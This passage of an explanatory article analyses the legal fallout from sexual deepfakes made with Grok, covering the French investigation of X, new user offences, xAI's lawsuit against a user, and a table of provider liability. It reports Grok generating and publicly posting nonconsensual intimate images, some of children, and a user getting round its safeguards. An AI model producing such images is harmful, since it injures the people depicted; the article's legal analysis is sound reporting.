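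X "categorically denies any wrongdoing". In July 2025 it called the investigation politically motivated and said it had not complied with demands for its recommendation algorithm and real-time data on all users' posts. X called the February search "staged", and Musk called it a "political attack".

That objection has some merit against the original complaint. A politician reported X for favouring certain opinions, and the offence of falsifying a data-processing system comes from a law written against hackers. Applying that offence to a company that changes its own algorithm would extend it considerably. The objection is weak against the charges about deepfakes and child abuse images, which don't depend on anyone's politics. The Paris office also hasn't singled out Musk. Besides Telegram, it has investigated TikTok and the managers of the French-language site Coco, and in January 2026 it opened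 a judicial investigation of the streaming company Kick and its managers after a man's death (Parquet de Paris, 2026).

In an April letter, the US Justice Department refused to help with the French case against X and accused France of trying to regulate an American business through prosecution, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Petrequin cites. About three weeks later, the department voluntarily sent Paris information about CFake, along with a server seized in the United States. It therefore objected to the case against X, not to prosecuting people over deepfakes. The refusal matters because messages between xAI's managers are probably stored in the United States. The judges still have whatever investigators seized in Paris, and X's employees can testify.

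They also have help from e-Enfance (2026), a French child-protection association. It joined the case in June as a civil party, which lets it see the file and seek damages. It says it repeatedly alerted the French regulator that X had stopped using a system for detecting child abuse material and had left reported posts online. Records of such reports could help prosecutors show what X knew about particular images. That evidence is harder for X to dismiss than evidence about the service in general.

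### What users can be guilty of

In England and Wales, intentionally creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent has been a crime since 6 February 2026, unless the creator reasonably believed that the adult consented. Requesting one is also an offence. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the accused meant to distress the person depicted or show the image to anyone. Making a realistic indecent image of a child has been illegal since the 1990s.

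During the January surge, sharing such an image was a crime, but making one was not yet. A user who asked @Grok for one in a public thread did not post it himself, so a prosecutor would have to argue that the user shared it by causing Grok to publish it. That argument is reasonable because the user knew where the reply would appear.

France's deepfake offence raises the same question because it punishes distribution. But it covers content "of a sexual nature" and does not require intimate parts to be visible, so it could extend to some of the bikini pictures that the EU's ban on AI tools leaves out.

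In Ireland, police had opened 200 investigations into images made with Grok by 14 January and 244 by 3 March, about half of them concerning child sexual abuse material. In Canada, members of parliament amended Bill C-16 in April so that its offences would cover AI-generated and "nearly nude" intimate images. They voted down a proposal to include humiliating pictures of the kind Grok's users had requested, such as those showing a woman in a transparent swimsuit or covered in blood or bruises. Prosecutors would therefore need some other offence to bring charges over an image of a bruised but clothed woman.

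By early December 2026, there were few if any public reports of convictions for images made specifically with Grok. xAI says its reports in 2026 led to at least 244 arrests (which happens to equal the Irish number), but an arrest may end without a charge. The surge was also less than a year old, and police need time to examine devices and trace accounts.

### xAI's lawsuit against a user

xAI filed its own case in Texas in July against a 67-year-old man. It accuses him of using Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to 24matins' *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI après des demandes de deepfakes* (2026), and of getting around its safeguards to do so, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026). This is a civil suit. Only public prosecutors can seek a prison sentence.

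The suit fits X's January warning that it would treat people who prompt Grok to make illegal content like people who upload it. *xAI d'Elon Musk, ne pouvant plus nier que Grok génère du contenu*, an article on the French technology site Developpez.com, interprets the suit as an attempt to present xAI as the maker of a neutral tool, so that users are held liable in future cases. That is plausible, but xAI may simply want to deter offenders.

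X's position is right as a rule for users, because a man who requests a sexual image of a child is no less to blame than one who uploads it. But the rule works only if police can find him, so a company that wants users held responsible for their requests has to give investigators enough information to identify them. The American clearing house has complained that most of xAI's reports about AI-generated material lacked key information.

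### Does the user's guilt clear the provider?

When a man asks @Grok for a fake nude, xAI's software makes and publishes the image, so comparing his request to an upload doesn't excuse xAI. X has no part in making an image that a user uploads. The man's guilt doesn't remove xAI's part in making and publishing the fake. Under the French rules on complicity, his guilt even helps the prosecution, because a company can be an accomplice only if there is an offence to assist.

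xAI's better defence is that no employee saw the picture. Every phone company knows that some customers plan crimes, and nobody thinks that this general knowledge makes it an accomplice. But a phone company can't listen to every call and refuse to connect the criminal ones. Grok processes every request and can decline it, as rival chatbots did when Reuters gave them the same requests. The more common the crime and the easier it is to prevent, the less convincing the comparison becomes.

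The strength of the criminal case depends largely on what the people in charge knew and wanted. In each row below, the user has already committed a crime.

| What the provider's managers knew or wanted | Criminal case against them or the company |
|---|---|
| A user defeated a working filter in a way nobody had anticipated | Very weak |
| They should have foreseen the pictures but gave them no thought | Weak for intentional offences; regulators and civil courts may still act |
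| They knew that users regularly made illegal pictures and left the tool unchanged | Arguable complicity, and stronger the longer they waited |
| They wanted the pictures because these attracted users | Strong |

The public evidence puts Musk's companies closest to the third row for the days after 28 December. The preceding months are harder to place there. Employees say they warned managers, but prosecutors would have to show who received those warnings and that the pictures at that time were illegal. After January the companies can point to real restrictions, so a prosecutor would need to prove that managers knew these were failing. The tests that journalists published that month are useful evidence because the reporters told xAI what Grok was still producing.
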